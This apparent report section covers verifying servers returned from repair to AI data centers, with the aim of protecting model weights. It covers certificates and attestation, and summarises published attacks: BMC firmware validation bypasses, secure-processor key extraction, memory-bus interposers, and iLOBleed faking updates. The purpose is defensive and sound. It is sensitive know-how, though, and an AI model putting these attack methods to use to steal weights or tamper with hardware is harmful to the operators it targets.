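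Days later, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported a claim that the security company Sepio had found an implant in a telecommunications firm's Supermicro server, which appeared on the network as two devices. Three experts who had analyzed foreign implants for the US Department of Defense considered the detection method sound. Supermicro said it knew of no unauthorized components, according to DV Hardware. Sepio could not examine the chip further after the customer removed the server. No analysis of the chip has been published, so outsiders cannot confirm or rule out the implant.

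The lack of a confirmed case is to be expected if attackers have easier options, and many do. Remote intrusion needs no courier, workshop or accomplice, and the attacker can repeat it against many targets. Schneier (2014), in *JETPLOW*, reproduces a leaked NSA catalog entry for a lasting firmware implant in Cisco firewalls. The NSA, which also intercepted parcels, had deployed the implant widely and could install it remotely if another of its tools was already on the firewall.

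Securing Hardware says hardware attacks should always be part of the threat model, but it considers searching production equipment for implants a waste of money for any organization that has not first met a list of conditions. A thorough examination is expensive because it has to cover every component on a server motherboard: at least ten or so with firmware, around a hundred active logic components and around a thousand passive ones.

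RAND's report makes a strong case that the cost argument does not hold for every attacker. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and identified 38 ways to steal model weights, including unauthorized physical access and compromised equipment. States with existing programs have already paid for the tools, training and access that such attacks need and can reuse them, so another operation costs them far less than it would cost an attacker starting from nothing. These states can afford both such attacks and remote intrusion, though remote intrusion may still be cheaper.

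According to RAND, many national security experts said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If so, counting known cases would badly underestimate the threat. Outsiders cannot check the experts' claim, and one could use the same reasoning to defend almost any fear about secret operations. The NSA's interceptions give the claim some support, since the public learned of them from a leak, nearly four years after the newsletter described them as routine work.

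RAND asked what attackers could do, not how often they do it, so its report does not establish that hardware implants are common, either. Its experts mostly agreed about digital attacks but gave widely varying answers on physical access, supply chains and human agents, the categories that matter for repairs. They also disagreed more about the most capable attackers than about weaker ones. The report does not cover sabotage of a model.

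The price advantage of remote intrusion also depends on the target. NCC Group points out that an attacker must get into the management network before exploiting a flaw in a BMC, and that large organizations with mature security are unlikely to leave that network open to the internet. The NSA newsletter describes interception as valuable because it provides access to networks that are hard to enter. An operator who isolates the cluster and limits its outgoing traffic therefore makes hardware a relatively more attractive way in, though the same limits make it harder for an implant to send anything out. Repairs also give attackers many opportunities. An operator who gets back nine units a day readmits about 3,300 a year, and an attacker may need only one of them.

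Most operators are more likely to encounter problems that need no attacker, such as contaminated stock, outdated firmware or a part that doesn't match its label. Hardware implants are a realistic concern mainly for developers whose models a capable state would want to steal or sabotage. Changed firmware matters to both groups because it can result from a mistake, a remote intrusion or an attack in the workshop, and an operator who finds it may not be able to tell which.

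## Checking identity and parts against the record

An operator with a baseline can check whether a returned unit is the one on record and whether it contains the listed parts. The evidence can be a serial number on a label, one reported by software, or a key the device can prove it holds.

The label is the easiest identifier to fake, because anyone holding the unit can peel off the sticker or print a copy. The number that software reports comes from a memory chip inside the unit, so changing it requires access to that chip or to the firmware that reads it. A repair workshop usually has access to both. Invoices and repair tickets show both numbers, so neither is secret.

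A cryptographic key is much harder to fake. The device keeps a private key inside a chip designed never to release it. The matching public key appears in a certificate, in which the maker signs a statement that the key belongs to this device. To test the device, the operator's computer sends it a fresh value. The device signs the value with its private key, and the computer verifies the signature with the public key. A forger cannot reuse a recorded reply, because the next test uses a different value. The NIST guide by Diamond and colleagues includes such a test on Seagate hard drives. A server validated each drive's certificate against Seagate's own certificates, sent the drive a timestamp, and verified the signed reply.

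Such a test proves only that the chip holding the key is present and working. A workshop could leave that chip in place and change everything around it.

### Relabeled servers

A US criminal case illustrates the risk of relying on labels in an inspection. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to send American-made AI servers to China through Southeast Asia. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis (2026) report in *US charges three tied to Super Micro Computer with helping smuggle billions* that the group allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers, physical replicas that did not work, for the manufacturer's compliance staff to inspect after the real ones had left.

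According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors claim that surveillance cameras filmed a defendant and another person removing serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and putting them on dummy servers. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates the relabeling to shortly before a check by the US Commerce Department in December 2025. These are allegations, but MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion* reports that a consultant to Supermicro has admitted a role in a scheme to divert servers worth billions of dollars.

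Switching on a dummy would have exposed it, but testing units this way takes time in a warehouse full of boxed servers. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* mentions one inspection involving 2,107 servers. Repair staff receive a few units at a time and can switch on every one, so they have little excuse for accepting a label as proof of identity.

Looking up a genuine serial number can also reveal a problem. Cisco (2020) describes a company that bought heavily discounted network equipment from an unauthorized reseller and then had outages. The serial numbers showed that the equipment had originally gone to other companies. A lookup would show the same for a legitimate refurbished replacement, so the operator needs the vendor to confirm, separately from the delivery, that it assigned that serial number to the repair.

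Cisco also puts security labels on its products and advises that, on new products from authorized sellers, the label's date should fit the date of the transaction. That test is of little use for a refurbished switch, which may be years older than the repair.

### Counterfeit switches

In fall 2019, an IT company found that some of its Cisco Catalyst 2960-X switches stopped working after a software upgrade. It later learned that they were suspected counterfeits. *The Fake Cisco* (Janushkevich, 2020) describes how the security firm F-Secure examined two of the company's counterfeit switches alongside a genuine one. The upgrade had disabled one of the counterfeits, but the other still worked.

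F-Secure compared two counterfeit switches with a genuine one and found few differences on the outside. One counterfeit's port numbers were whiter than the genuine switch's and slightly misaligned. Inside, both counterfeits lacked a holographic sticker. They also had a different memory chip, but the genuine switch was a later hardware version, so F-Secure could not tell whether the chip was a sign of forgery or an ordinary design change. An operator comparing a returned switch with another of the same model could have the same difficulty unless the baseline records the hardware version.

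F-Secure also compared the serial numbers that the switches reported at start-up with the labels on their parts. Janushkevich notes that a mismatch indicates a replaced part, which does not by itself make the switch counterfeit. After a repair, only the parts listed on the invoice should show a mismatch.

F-Secure also found that the software stored on the working counterfeit had the same hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, as Cisco's original. The disabled switch reported valid digital signatures on its software and passed its temperature and fan tests, but it failed a separate check in which Cisco's software tries to authenticate the hardware.

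The counterfeits passed that authentication only because their makers had altered the boot process. Each switch modified Cisco's software in memory after loading it, so that the software accepted the hardware as genuine. The upgrade overwrote the altered boot code, so the switches failed authentication and stopped working.

In this design the switch examined itself, so anyone who controlled its boot code could decide the result. Operators checking a returned unit should therefore send the challenge and verify the reply on their own computers. Altered firmware cannot produce a valid signature without access to the right key, though it might still relay the challenge to a genuine chip elsewhere.

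F-Secure concluded with reasonable confidence that the counterfeits had no backdoors, and that the changes served only to get past authenticity and licensing checks. It could not analyze the code in one added chip, which appeared to be encrypted. That chip was on a redesigned circuit board, and to make the board the counterfeiters needed either Cisco's design files or an expensive effort to copy genuine boards. If counterfeiters will do that much engineering for the profit on a 48-port switch, a state that wants a model's weights could presumably pay for it too.

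### How a platform certificate works

A platform certificate is a signed list of a machine's components that also identifies a key held in that machine. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry standards organization, defines the format. The key is usually in a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that is often on the motherboard. Creating and checking a certificate takes five steps:

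1. The chip's manufacturer gives each TPM its own key, called an endorsement key, and signs a certificate for it.
2. The server maker assembles the machine, and a factory tool reads the manufacturer, model and serial number of its parts.
3. The server maker puts this list in a platform certificate, names the TPM's endorsement certificate as the "holder", and signs the result.
4. After delivery, the customer's verification tool checks the server maker's signature and confirms that the TPM in the machine is the one that the certificate names.
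5. The tool reads the parts again and reports any that differ from the list.

Diamond and colleagues reproduce a certificate issued by the computer maker HP. Its holder is a TPM made by the chip company Infineon, and its listed components include an HP chassis.

Editing the list invalidates the signature, and a certificate copied to another machine fails at the fourth step because that machine has a different TPM. The certificate therefore does not need especially secure storage. The Dell and HP laptops in the NIST project kept theirs on an ordinary disk partition, and Intel offered its certificates for download.

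The customer needs to get the maker's root certificate, which anchors the chain of signatures, from a reliable source. If the workshop supplied both this and the platform certificate, it could have signed any parts list it liked.

The certificate protects the listed parts less well than it protects the TPM. The TPM can prove its identity with a key, but many parts only report a model and serial number, which the tool compares with the text on the list. A substituted network card with a copied serial number would match. Components with their own keys, such as the Seagate drives, avoid this problem. The comparison omits parts that report nothing. Diamond and colleagues expect a newer standard, the Security Protocol and Data Model, to let a server communicate securely with more of its components.

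### NIST's prototype

Diamond and colleagues built their system around three servers, each with its manufacturer's own tool:

| Server | Verification tool | Source of the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Dell PowerEdge R650 | Secured Component Verification (SCV) | The server's BMC |
| HPE ProLiant DL360 | Platform Certificate Verification Tool (PCVT) | The server, through its BMC |
| Server with an Intel S2600WT board | Transparent Supply Chain | Intel's web portal |

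They connected the Seagate drives to the Intel server and also tested laptops from Dell, HP and Lenovo. For the Dell and HP laptops, they used software from the US National Security Agency to compare the parts with the certificate. A product from the security company Eclypsium checked for unexpected or outdated firmware.

In the first of the project's three scenarios, the manufacturer or the customer creates the signed record. In the second, an administrator checks a newly delivered machine against that record before putting it into service. The administrators started the Dell and HPE servers over the network from a separate operating system containing the tool, so the check did not depend on software already on the disks. The guide recommends keeping the machine on an isolated network until it passes, and this would make equal sense for a repaired machine.

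In the third scenario, software repeats the check while the machine is in use. The team simulated component swaps to test for them. For Intel's system, the team supplied the component record of a different machine, then repeated the test with the wrong platform certificate. Validation failed both times. For the laptop software, the team changed the virtual hardware of a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. The organization's configuration management system, which compares machines with their approved settings, detected the failures.

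These tests show that the tools detect when a machine does not match its record, but not what would happen if an attacker fitted a different part that reported the expected serial number. Diamond and colleagues describe no test in which someone swapped a component in a physical server while it was running. They also state that the work was not a red-team exercise, in which testers try to defeat the system as an attacker would.

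The scope also excludes anything the customer cannot verify electronically, so it leaves out inspection of the boards. The NSA's software is a proof of concept that its developers do not intend for production. None of the listed machines was a GPU server or a network switch.

The project tested one physical alarm, on an HP laptop. When a sensor detected that someone had removed the cover, the laptop locked until an administrator intervened. A legitimate repair would also set off this alarm, so the alarm record on a returned unit would be useful mainly to compare with the times in the workshop's report.

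### What the vendors' tools cover

*What Is the Best Supply-Chain Solution to Verify Server Configurations?*, written by Prowess Consulting and published by Dell, compares Dell's SCV tool with HPE's PCVT. It favors Dell's product and is best treated as vendor material. Dell's tool took 31 seconds to verify one server. HPE's took 659 seconds, including 531 to install the tool and download the certificates. The final automated comparison took two seconds with HPE's tool and nine with Dell's.

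Verifying nine returned servers a day would take about five minutes with Dell's tool and 99 minutes with HPE's. Either is manageable, so speed matters less here than what the reports contain. Repair staff who expect one new part need to see whether it is the only difference. In Prowess Consulting's failure test, Dell's tool identified the mismatched components, while HPE's reported only that the platform components had failed verification.

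Dell's tool communicates with the BMC, so it can check a server whose main system is switched off. However, the BMC both proves the server's identity and helps report its parts. If someone has altered the BMC's firmware, the list of parts could be false even though the key is genuine.

Supermicro offers a similar service, under a paid license, for its 13th-generation systems. The customer uses Supermicro's software to collect a file of measurements through the BMC and uploads it to the company's portal. Supermicro compares the file with the record from manufacture and returns a report on components and firmware. The company claims this detects any change in the hardware, but the portal can only compare what is in the file. The customer also has to trust Supermicro to make the comparison correctly.

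It is unclear how well these tools cover GPUs. Diamond and colleagues report that in 2022 Intel's tool read the motherboard, chassis, processor, memory, batteries, power supplies, drives, start-up firmware, and keyboard, pointing and network devices. Their list does not mention GPUs, and neither do the server configurations in the Prowess test. Supermicro's description is broad enough to include GPU servers but does not specify whether the report lists each GPU.

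When an operator sends away only the GPU tray of a server, the motherboard and any TPM on it stay in the building. After the tray returns, the TPM will prove its identity just as before, but that does not verify the tray. If the certificate does not cover the tray, the workshop could return a different tray and the server would still pass. Detecting a swap therefore depends on whether the certificate lists the GPUs and network cards, and on whether those parts can prove their identity or only report serial numbers. An operator should ask the vendor about both before buying.

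The Catalyst switch's software authenticates the hardware at start-up, and Cisco's *Brand Protection* page offers customers a free check of whether their network devices are authentic. Both checks are meant to detect counterfeits, so a genuine switch that somebody altered in a workshop might still pass.

### When the motherboard is replaced

Suppose a server's motherboard fails and a technician fits a new one. The TPM was on the old board, so the server now has a different chip with a different endorsement key. The processors, memory, drives and network cards are still the originals. The old certificate has a valid signature, but it names a chip that is no longer there, so verification correctly fails.

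A failed key check does not show whether the rest of the server is intact. If the machine cannot prove that it holds the expected key, Dell's tool, for example, reports a failure before comparing any components. The operator still has to account for any differences between the current inventory and the baseline before anyone issues a new certificate. Otherwise, the certificate could record an unexplained change as approved.

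The vendor can issue a new certificate. For servers, Dell's technicians use special tools in the field to generate a new list of parts, and Dell signs it with the authority that signed the original. In Intel's system, the customer's administrator uploads the new configuration and Intel regenerates the certificate. Diamond and colleagues carried out Intel's procedure successfully on laptops.

In both cases, the operator has to trust the vendor's signing service and whoever collected the list. Dell's procedure relies on the technician and the technician's tools, even though the technician's work is part of what the operator wants to check. The new signature carries the same authority as the factory's, but nobody at the factory has inspected the repaired machine. If the technician had fitted an extra card, the new certificate could list it as a legitimate part.

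TCG's specification also allows a delta certificate, which lists changes since the original (base) certificate. The machine's owner generally issues it, and later repairs can add further deltas, forming a chain. The operator still relies on the manufacturer for unchanged parts, but relies on whoever issued the delta, normally its own staff, for the changes. The chain also preserves the repair history, which would be lost if the operator replaced the whole certificate without keeping the old one.

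A delta works well for a new memory module or network card. It is probably not enough for the motherboard in this example, because the chain would still lead back to a base certificate that names the old TPM. Diamond and colleagues do not describe using a delta after replacing a TPM. An operator planning this should first confirm that its verification tool will accept the resulting chain, and arrange for a new base certificate if it won't.

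The operator can also issue the whole certificate itself. The NIST project simulated this on Dell and HP laptops in its first phase, using open-source software to create the certificates. The operator no longer has to trust the vendor's signing service, but it has to protect its own signing key and trust the staff who use it. It still depends on the TPM's manufacturer for the endorsement certificate, and on the repaired machine to report its parts accurately.

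An operator's certificate shows only that the server has not changed since the operator signed the certificate. If the workshop had already altered the board, the certificate would record the altered board. Staff should therefore sign after the other checks, not when the server arrives.

None of these certificates shows where the new motherboard came from. To check this, the operator could ask the vendor to send the board's serial number and the TPM's endorsement certificate before shipping the board, through a channel that the carrier and technician do not control. When the board arrives, the operator challenges the TPM and compares the response with what the vendor sent. A match would show that the TPM is the one the vendor assigned to the repair, but not that the rest of the board is unaltered.

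### When the manufacturer's record is out of date

Repairs can also make the manufacturer's records wrong, which matters when a supplier finds a problem after delivery. A white paper from IPC, an electronics industry association, explains this with hypothetical examples based on its IPC-1792 standard. Under the standard, each factory passes digital certificates along the supply chain with its products and keeps a list of the certificates for what it has shipped. These certificates record where parts came from and are separate from the platform certificates in a server.

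In the main example, a hard drive factory has a security incident and notifies its customer. The customer searches its list and passes the warning on until it reaches the company that sold the finished system, which warns the owner. By then, a maintenance firm has already replaced the suspect drive with a sound one.

If nobody has updated the manufacturer's record, the owner receives a warning about the whole system. The warning does not identify the drive, so even an owner who remembers replacing it cannot tell that the replacement may have removed the threat. The owner may shut down a working system unnecessarily. In an AI cluster, this could mean taking many servers out of a training run because of parts that are no longer in them.

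Updating the record causes a different problem, because the manufacturer sees that the suspect drive is no longer in use and may not send a warning. The owner then never learns that the drive could have done damage before it was removed. The record therefore needs to keep the old drive's entry, with its installation and removal dates.

Independent repairers make this harder. A maintenance company in the manufacturer's group can share its records within the group, but an unaffiliated local firm may have no way to. If the replacement drive later comes under suspicion, the warning arrives through the repairer, which knows about the part but not about the system it went into, so the owner has to search its repair history to find the affected machine.

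The Dell motherboards of 2010 show why the connection matters. Dell's service scheduler had a record of which server had received a new board, so the company could contact the server's owner. If an independent firm had installed the board from its own stock, Dell might not have known whom to call.

IPC proposes a shared configuration database that the customer, the equipment vendors and the maintenance companies keep up to date. This would shorten the search, but it would also let outsiders see which parts are in which machines, and an attacker inside one of those companies could use this to choose a target. A developer with valuable model weights may prefer to keep the full record itself and give each vendor only the entries for the parts it supplied. The developer would then have to match incoming warnings with machines on its own, using the serial number, location, installation date and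 removal date of every part, including those already returned to a vendor.

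## What a returned unit's firmware can prove

A network card can match the parts list and still run altered firmware, so the operator also needs evidence about the code inside each part. The quickest source is attestation, a signed report from the device about its own firmware. Software can request these reports from thousands of machines a day, but they come from the hardware under suspicion. Staff can instead use separate equipment to read the memory chip that stores the firmware, or overwrite the firmware with a copy they trust. Both methods take longer, and neither works on every component.

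### How a device reports its firmware

The Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023), a design from an industry group that shares plans for data-center hardware, sets out the general procedure. For a network card it works roughly like this:

1. When the card starts, its root of trust (the hardware and code whose correct behaviour every later check assumes) computes a hash of the first firmware due to run. Each layer of firmware then measures the next before starting it.
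2. A verifier, which can be a program on the operator's own computer, sends the card a fresh random number.
3. The card signs its measurements and the number with a private attestation key.
4. The verifier checks the signature and follows the card's certificates back to the manufacturer.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, the known-good measurements for that card. The operator's system then admits the card, repairs it, isolates it or disables it.

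A matching hash is strong evidence that the measured code is the approved code, because constructing a different file with the same hash is impractical. A mismatch shows only that something differs, which could be anything from one changed setting to a complete replacement.

A GPU server contains many devices with firmware. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) describes how Google checks machines with several roots of trust, such as one for the main processor and another for a network card. For each machine, Google writes a signed policy listing every root of trust with its hardware identity, expected firmware, expected measurement at each stage of start-up, and position in the machine. Just before a machine receives work, Google's scheduler challenges all the roots of trust and compares their replies with the policy. A component such as the BMC carries the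 messages but doesn't sign them, so altered BMC firmware could block a reply but not forge one.

Google generates a new policy and revokes the old one whenever the intended hardware or software changes, including after a repair that swaps parts. As with a new platform certificate, an operator who copies this system should take the parts list from the approved repair, not from what the repaired machine reports.

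A failed attestation is weak evidence of an attack. Google Cloud attributes most failures to bugs in software rollouts, and its repair system first tries to reinstall the machine's software automatically. That makes sense for a machine that never left the building, but if the machine has just come back from a workshop, staff should copy its firmware before anything overwrites it, or they may lose the only evidence of what happened.

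Refurbished parts can also carry a previous owner's keys. In the Open Compute Project's design, a device's owner can install a key that the device uses to verify updates to its critical configuration. The vendor or the new owner is supposed to remove this key when the device changes hands. If neither does, a previous customer could still authorize configuration changes to a card in the operator's cluster. The operator should ask the vendor to confirm that it cleared earlier owners' keys, and check the key by attestation on devices that report it.

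### Four premises behind a pass

A passed attestation supports the conclusion that a unit's firmware is trustworthy only if four things are true:

1. The component that takes the measurements is unaltered.
2. Nobody has extracted the key that signs them.
3. The reference values cover every component that matters.
4. Nothing outside the measured components can do harm.

Researchers have found each of these false on some commercial server hardware. Most of the cases come from laboratories, and several require access that a repair workshop routinely has.

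### Whether the measuring component is intact

Supermicro's BMCs check a digital signature before they accept new firmware. In January 2025 the company published patches for three flaws that NVIDIA's security researchers had found, including one that let altered firmware pass this check. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) describes how the firmware security company Binarly got around the patch for that flaw. Binarly also found a similar flaw on another board, the X13SEM-F, which has a root of trust for the BMC according to its documentation.

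On the X13SEM-F, Binarly installed BMC firmware with an altered kernel, the core of the operating system. The BMC accepted the firmware as genuine and ran it. The root of trust had checked only the bootloader, the small program that starts the kernel, so everything after the bootloader ran unchecked.

An attacker needs administrative access to the BMC to do this, or has to trick an administrator into installing the altered file, according to Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*. A technician whose job includes updating the BMC could meet either condition with little difficulty. MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025), the public record of the X13SEM-F flaw, lists no known exploitation but rates the technical impact as total.

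Supermicro confirmed the flaws and issued fixes, and Binarly bypassed those too. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, concludes that the January 2026 patches work, after more than a year and three rounds of repairs, but he notes that Supermicro still signs firmware for the two boards with the same keys. He also notes that on the X13SEM-F, the new checks run inside the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an attacker who already controls the BMC might be able to skip them. Binarly sells tools that detect such flaws, so it has an interest in publicizing them, but it released working examples and Supermicro did not dispute them.

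A board that came back from a workshop in 2025 with a valid signature and the newest firmware could therefore have been running altered code. Installing the 2026 patch closes the gap on a clean BMC, but if the BMC already runs altered code, that code may control the installation.

AMD's server processors have a comparable component, a small secure processor that starts before the main cores and signs attestation reports. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used software alone to run their own code on this secure processor in the EPYC 7003 (Milan) generation. The attacker needs to change the firmware in the motherboard's flash chip, which the BMC can do.

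AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes this as a legacy attack that firmware from 2021 already prevents. That is true of a server running the newer firmware. However, the secure processor's first code is permanently built into the chip, and Shen and Qin point out that it does not stop anyone from reinstalling vulnerable firmware. A workshop could do this and return a server that starts normally. An operator who requests attestation would see the old version number, as long as the signing key is still secret.

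### Whether the signing key is still secret

AMD designed the signing key in these processors to change with each firmware version. The chip starts from a secret root value and hashes it repeatedly, fewer times for newer versions. In simplified form, version 20 gets the value after 235 hashes and version 21 gets the value after 234. Anyone with version 21's value can hash it once more to get version 20's, but getting version 21's value from version 20's would require reversing the hash, which is impractical. So old firmware with a flaw cannot sign as new firmware.

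All of this depends on the root value staying secret, because anyone who has it can derive the key for every version. Shen and Qin extracted it from Milan processors with software alone, after getting their own code onto the secure processor. They could then produce valid reports for any firmware version, including versions the machine was not running. They told AMD in April 2026. AMD replied that it saw no need for action, because the attack depends on the flaw it had already disclosed.

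This reply does not solve the problem for a repaired server. A workshop can install old firmware, extract the root value, and put the current firmware back before shipping. The server would then pass a genuine attestation on arrival. Anyone with the root value could alter the firmware later, perhaps over the network, and forge attestation reports from then on. Another firmware update would not help, because the new key would come from the same root value.

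Attackers can also get keys by watching memory. Server processors offer trusted execution environments, areas of memory that the processor encrypts so even the machine's administrator cannot read them. Intel runs part of its attestation system inside one. In 2025, academic teams published three attacks that used an interposer between a memory module and its slot: WireTap (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*), Battering RAM (KU Leuven, on its own researchers' work) and TEE.fail (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*, 2026).

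| Attack | Memory type | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation key |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 (newer) | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation key from a fully updated server, and signing keys from a protected program on an AMD server |

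The prices matter because specialists had relied on such attacks being expensive. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment, but built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. The attacks are also quick. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* gives 45 minutes for the WireTap key extraction, and Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) gives three minutes for TEE.fail. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel, but a workshop that has the server can boot any operating system on it.

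All three attacks exploit how these processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value, so someone who records the memory traffic can recognize repeats. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix this in current processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes that the organization holding a machine should endorse it, describes waiting for a hardware fix as unrealistic.

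AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a remedy, because AMD's protections do not cover physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states the same position. That position is defensible for a server in a locked hall, where the building provides physical protection. A server in a repair workshop has lost that protection, and a key copied there can remain useful after the server returns. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

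Intel suggests that owners identify the processors they control by the certificates those processors hold, and Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only processors known to be in secure places. A list of accepted processors keeps out an attacker with a key from some other machine. It does not help if the workshop copied the key of the operator's own processor, which is already on the list. The operator could remove a processor from the list when its server leaves the building, and decide afterwards whether to put it back.

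TEE.fail also affects GPUs, though Chuang and colleagues did not extract a key from one. They passed the check by presenting a validly signed NVIDIA attestation from a GPU in a different computer, while running GPU work without any of the promised protection. Comparing the GPU's identity with the baseline would catch an attestation borrowed from someone else's GPU, but not if a workshop kept the operator's original GPU running and relayed its attestations. An operator can make this harder by testing the returned tray on an isolated network, where it has no route to another machine.

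The TPM, the security chip behind the platform certificates in the previous section, has also had security flaws. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* describes a flaw in widely shared TPM code that could let an attacker read data stored in the TPM. It affects AMD's firmware TPMs, which are software inside the processor rather than separate chips. Club386's *AMD just confirmed its CPUs have a TPM vulnerability* reports flaws that could let an attacker with privileged access to the machine falsify attestation keys. AMD has been working with motherboard makers on updates since May 2026, so a replacement board stored since the spring may lack them.

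### What the reference values leave out

In the Open Compute Project's design, each device reports only on its own firmware. A storage controller, for example, may pass messages to a drive behind it but isn't responsible for verifying the drive. To check a tray with eight GPUs and eight network cards, the operator needs 16 separate replies, plus one from every other component with firmware. If one card cannot reply, the operator knows nothing about its firmware, even if the other 15 replies match.

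The reports also differ in how many layers of firmware they cover. The Open Compute Project requires a root of trust to measure at least the lowest layer and the first security settings, and leaves the firmware itself to measure later layers. On the X13SEM-F, a report that covered only the bootloader would have matched the reference value while the altered kernel was running.

Operators should therefore ask vendors, before buying, which components can attest and how far into start-up the measurements go. They also need reference values for every firmware version that a workshop might install. Without those values, a legitimate update triggers the same alarm as tampering, and staff soon learn to ignore the alarm.

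The operator's list should contain only approved versions, because any genuine firmware passes a signature check, including old firmware with published flaws. Ivanov found that he could downgrade the X13SEM-F from version 01.04.15 to 01.02.33, though the 2026 patches block such downgrades. If the list still contains the older version because it was current last year, a returned board running it will pass.

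When a vendor publishes no reference value, the operator can compare the component with others of the same model and version in the cluster. A card that differs from 500 others deserves a closer look. The comparison misses a problem shared by the whole batch, as with Dell's service motherboards in 2010, so at least some of the cards should have come through a different supply route.

### Harm from outside the measured components

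The Battering RAM attack leaves every measurement correct. Its interposer is not firmware, reports no version and changes none of the code that the roots of trust measure. SecurityWeek reports that it can stay inactive to avoid detection. A test could therefore miss it both on the day the server returns and a month later.

KU Leuven lists data-center maintenance staff as one way an attacker could get the brief physical access the attack needs. It also warns that the attack leaves no trace, which presumably means no trace in software, since the interposer is visible while it is in the server. Finding it requires physical inspection.

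Intel recommends an integrity mode for memory encryption, available on its newer fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, as additional protection against attacks such as Battering RAM. It is less clear that this mode would help against an interposer that only observes memory traffic. If a server's memory is not encrypted, an interposer would not need to defeat any encryption to read it.

These interposers sat at the main processor's memory modules, not at the memory beside the GPUs. They would still be useful to someone who wanted a model's weights, because the weights often pass through main memory when a server loads or saves a model.

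Attestation is still well worth using because it reliably catches a technician who loaded the wrong version, a replacement card with outdated firmware, and an attacker who altered a measured file but could not compromise the key. These are the cases most operators will face. A pass is much weaker evidence if a state had the server for two weeks.

### Reading the flash chip from outside

Supermicro's BMCs and AMD's secure processor both load firmware from flash chips on the motherboard. A technician can attach a separate reader to such a chip while the server is off and copy its contents. The suspect firmware does not run during this process, so it cannot falsify the result. This method does not depend on any signing key, and it produces a complete copy that a specialist can study later, whereas attestation produces only hashes.

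The copy is hard to interpret because flash chips also store settings, logs and serial numbers, so even two uncompromised boards rarely have identical contents. The staff need to know which regions should match the vendor's file. Ivanov lists the regions in the firmware for one Supermicro board, where five are signed and one is not. An unsigned region may hold only harmless data, but comparing the copy with the vendor's file can't establish that by itself.

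A flash reader also cannot copy the permanent code inside AMD's secure processor or tell whether anyone has extracted a key. *Hello Again* (2026) describes attacks that use a custom circuit board at a laptop's flash chip, so the processor may not receive what the chip contains.

The main burden is labour. Somebody has to open the server, which the vendor's support terms may not allow, then find the right chips and attach the reader without damaging the board. At nine repairs a day, reading every chip on every unit is unrealistic, but reading two chips on the units whose motherboard or BMC was replaced may be manageable.

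### How rewriting can fail

If staff replace all the firmware with approved copies, they don't need to know whether the old firmware was sound. Shen and Qin recommend rewriting the flash chip with an official image to address the Milan flaw. AMD's advice, written for owners of a related workstation processor, is to use controls that prevent unauthorized changes to the flash chip.

Operators usually install firmware through the device's own updater, which is part of the firmware they want to replace. In December 2021 the Iranian security firm Amnpardaz reported malware that exploited this. The firm named it iLOBleed, after Integrated Lights-Out (iLO), the BMC in HPE servers. In *DIVD-2021-00039*, a case file from a Dutch vulnerability-disclosure institute, Hulshof describes it as the first known rootkit for iLO, meaning malware that hides itself while keeping control of the device.

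When an administrator tried to update an infected iLO, the malware blocked the update and simulated a successful one. According to SecurityWeek, it produced the right messages and logs and displayed the new version number. An operator who updated a returned server this way would have had a record of the new firmware while the malware remained on the chip.

The malware showed the new version number on iLO's old web page design, which HP had changed in later versions (The Record, 2021). An attentive administrator could have noticed the mismatch, but software that read only the version number would not have. The attackers seem to have used their control of the servers only to wipe the disks.

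Amnpardaz warned, as quoted by SecurityWeek, that an attacker with administrator privileges on the server could infect iLO even with iLO's network cable unplugged. According to HPE's notice, in a copy on BugZero, the problem affects only iLO 4, and HPE had disclosed and patched the underlying vulnerability in 2017. Nearly everything known about the malware's behaviour comes from Amnpardaz, but the faked updates do not depend on any unusual feature of HPE's design. Any updater that runs inside the firmware it replaces could in principle fake updates in the same way.

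Padvish's *What is iLO?* offers an open-source tool that copies the iLO firmware and compares it with a list of known versions. This comparison is better evidence than the updater's success message. But if the copy has to pass through the running iLO, malware there might falsify it too. It is safer to write the chip with separate equipment and read it back the same way.

Even a successful firmware rewrite destroys the evidence unless staff copy the old contents first, and it does nothing about an interposer or a stolen key. Many components, including most cards and drives, have no flash chip that a technician can easily reach, so the operator has to rely on their updaters and then check the result with attestation.

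### An order of steps for a server

The best order depends on which components can interfere with the others. Nothing the operator wants to examine should get a chance to run first, and components that can rewrite or restart others should be dealt with before them. For a server that comes back whole, that suggests the following:

1. Leave the server off. Read the flash chips of the BMC and the motherboard's start-up firmware from outside, keep the copies, and compare them with the approved versions.
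2. Write approved firmware to both chips from outside and read them back.
3. Start the server on an isolated network, from an operating system that the operator supplies, without any drives that hold valuable data.
4. Update the GPUs, network cards, drives and remaining components, clear any earlier owner's keys, and set new BMC passwords. Then disconnect the power completely, so that no old code is still running.
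5. Restart the server and request attestation from every component that supports it. Compare the replies, on the operator's own computer, with reference values drawn from the approved repair.
6. Run the diagnostics, save the new measurements as part of the baseline, and keep a list of the components that could not attest.

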